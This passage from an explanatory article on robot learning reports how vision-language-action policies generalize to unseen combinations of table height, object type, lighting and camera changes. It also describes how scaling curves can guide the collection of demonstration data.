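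The tests changed two factors at once, using values that appeared in the varied demonstrations but never together. The table lists results for the four pairs that include table height and the total for all ten pairs.

| Table height combined with | Varied, with earlier robot data | Varied, without it | Not varied, with earlier robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork type | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
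| Container type | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Table texture | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Fork position | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All ten pairs | 59 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 22 of 90 |

The policy needed both the varied demonstrations and the earlier robot data, which general image pretraining could not replace. On three of the pairs, policies that used a fixed, pretrained image encoder instead of the earlier robot data succeeded in at most 2 of 27 trials, compared with 15 of 27 for the best policy.

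The policy did worst on new combinations of table height and fork position. Both change where the gripper has to go, so a new pairing requires a grasp that no demonstration contains. Changing the fork's type hardly altered the movement, so the policy handled new combinations of fork type and table height well. For a robot like DeepMind's, this suggests recording several object arrangements at each new table height instead of one. The varied demonstrations included all the test heights, so these results provide little evidence about heights outside the data.

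Gao and colleagues also tried a staircase pattern, which still changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes in place. In simulation with five factors, it was the only economical pattern that clearly beat random combinations. Another changed every factor at once, so each surface texture appeared with only one camera position, as each cloth colour appeared with only one table height in the earlier example.

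In two kitchens that were not in the training data, the staircase policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and the one-at-a-time policy in 24, a difference too small to be sure of. A policy trained without variation succeeded in 1 of 40. In the trials with a higher table and a plastic fork, the staircase policy succeeded 7 times out of 10 and the one-at-a-time policy 3 times.

### Training on one change and testing on another

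The DeepMind policy improved under red and green light after training on blue light, but training on one kind of change often fails to help with another. The clearest example is OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on altered scenes. *LIBERO-RIG* tested both models under all eleven of its changes. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
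|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Fixed camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Fixed camera's field of view | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Wrist camera moved | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Table height | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| Commands executed in a rotated direction | 67.3 | 66.3 |

The extra training included changes to the fixed camera but not to the wrist camera, and the benefit did not extend even to the wrist camera. The two models were within two points of each other on every change except the first three in the table. An evaluation that varied only the fixed camera would have made OFT-Plus look much more robust in general than it is.

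The benchmark's designers saw the same thing when they trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The policy handled camera changes better on two groups of tasks, but its success rate on unchanged long tasks fell to 69%. A second training mixture with more long tasks brought that rate back up to 85% but lost most of the camera gains. Neither version beat the original overall.

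The transfer from blue light to red and green makes sense because the correct grasp is the same under all three colours, but it changes with table height.

### Dividing a limited budget

The factor with the lowest success rate is not always the best one to spend data on, since some weaknesses respond to new demonstrations much faster than others. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate this response before collecting more data. For one factor at a time, they remove its demonstrations from the training set, add them back in stages, and train a policy at each stage. They then fit the curve

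success = 1 − a × N^b, with b below zero

where N is the total number of demonstrations. Success here means the average over a range of changed conditions, so the curve includes any benefit that data on one factor has for the others.

Suppose a policy trained on 200 demonstrations succeeds half the time, and b is −0.8 for table height and −0.2 for lighting. The curves predict that 100 more demonstrations with varied heights would raise success to 64%, while 100 with varied lighting would raise it to 54%. Splitting 100 new demonstrations in proportion to these predicted gains would put 78 toward height and 22 toward lighting.

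In simulation, Zha and colleagues used a version that groups factors in pairs and collects all the extra data for the most promising pair. With 100 extra demonstrations, average success over five tasks was 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when the demonstrations were divided equally between the factors and 58.5% when they all went to the factor with the lowest success rate. Majumdar and colleagues chose their three conditions in a way similar to this last strategy, but spread the data over three factors. On real robots, using the curves to allocate data raised success by up to 26% over other strategies, but those tasks did not vary table height.

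The method takes a lot of computing because each curve needs about four trained policies, and each policy normally has to be tested in trials too. Zha and colleagues therefore tried replacing the trials with a measure of similarity between embeddings, much as RoboART does, and report that it guided data collection almost as well. For table height, this measure has the same weakness as RoboART, since similar embeddings do not show that the gripper closes at the right height.
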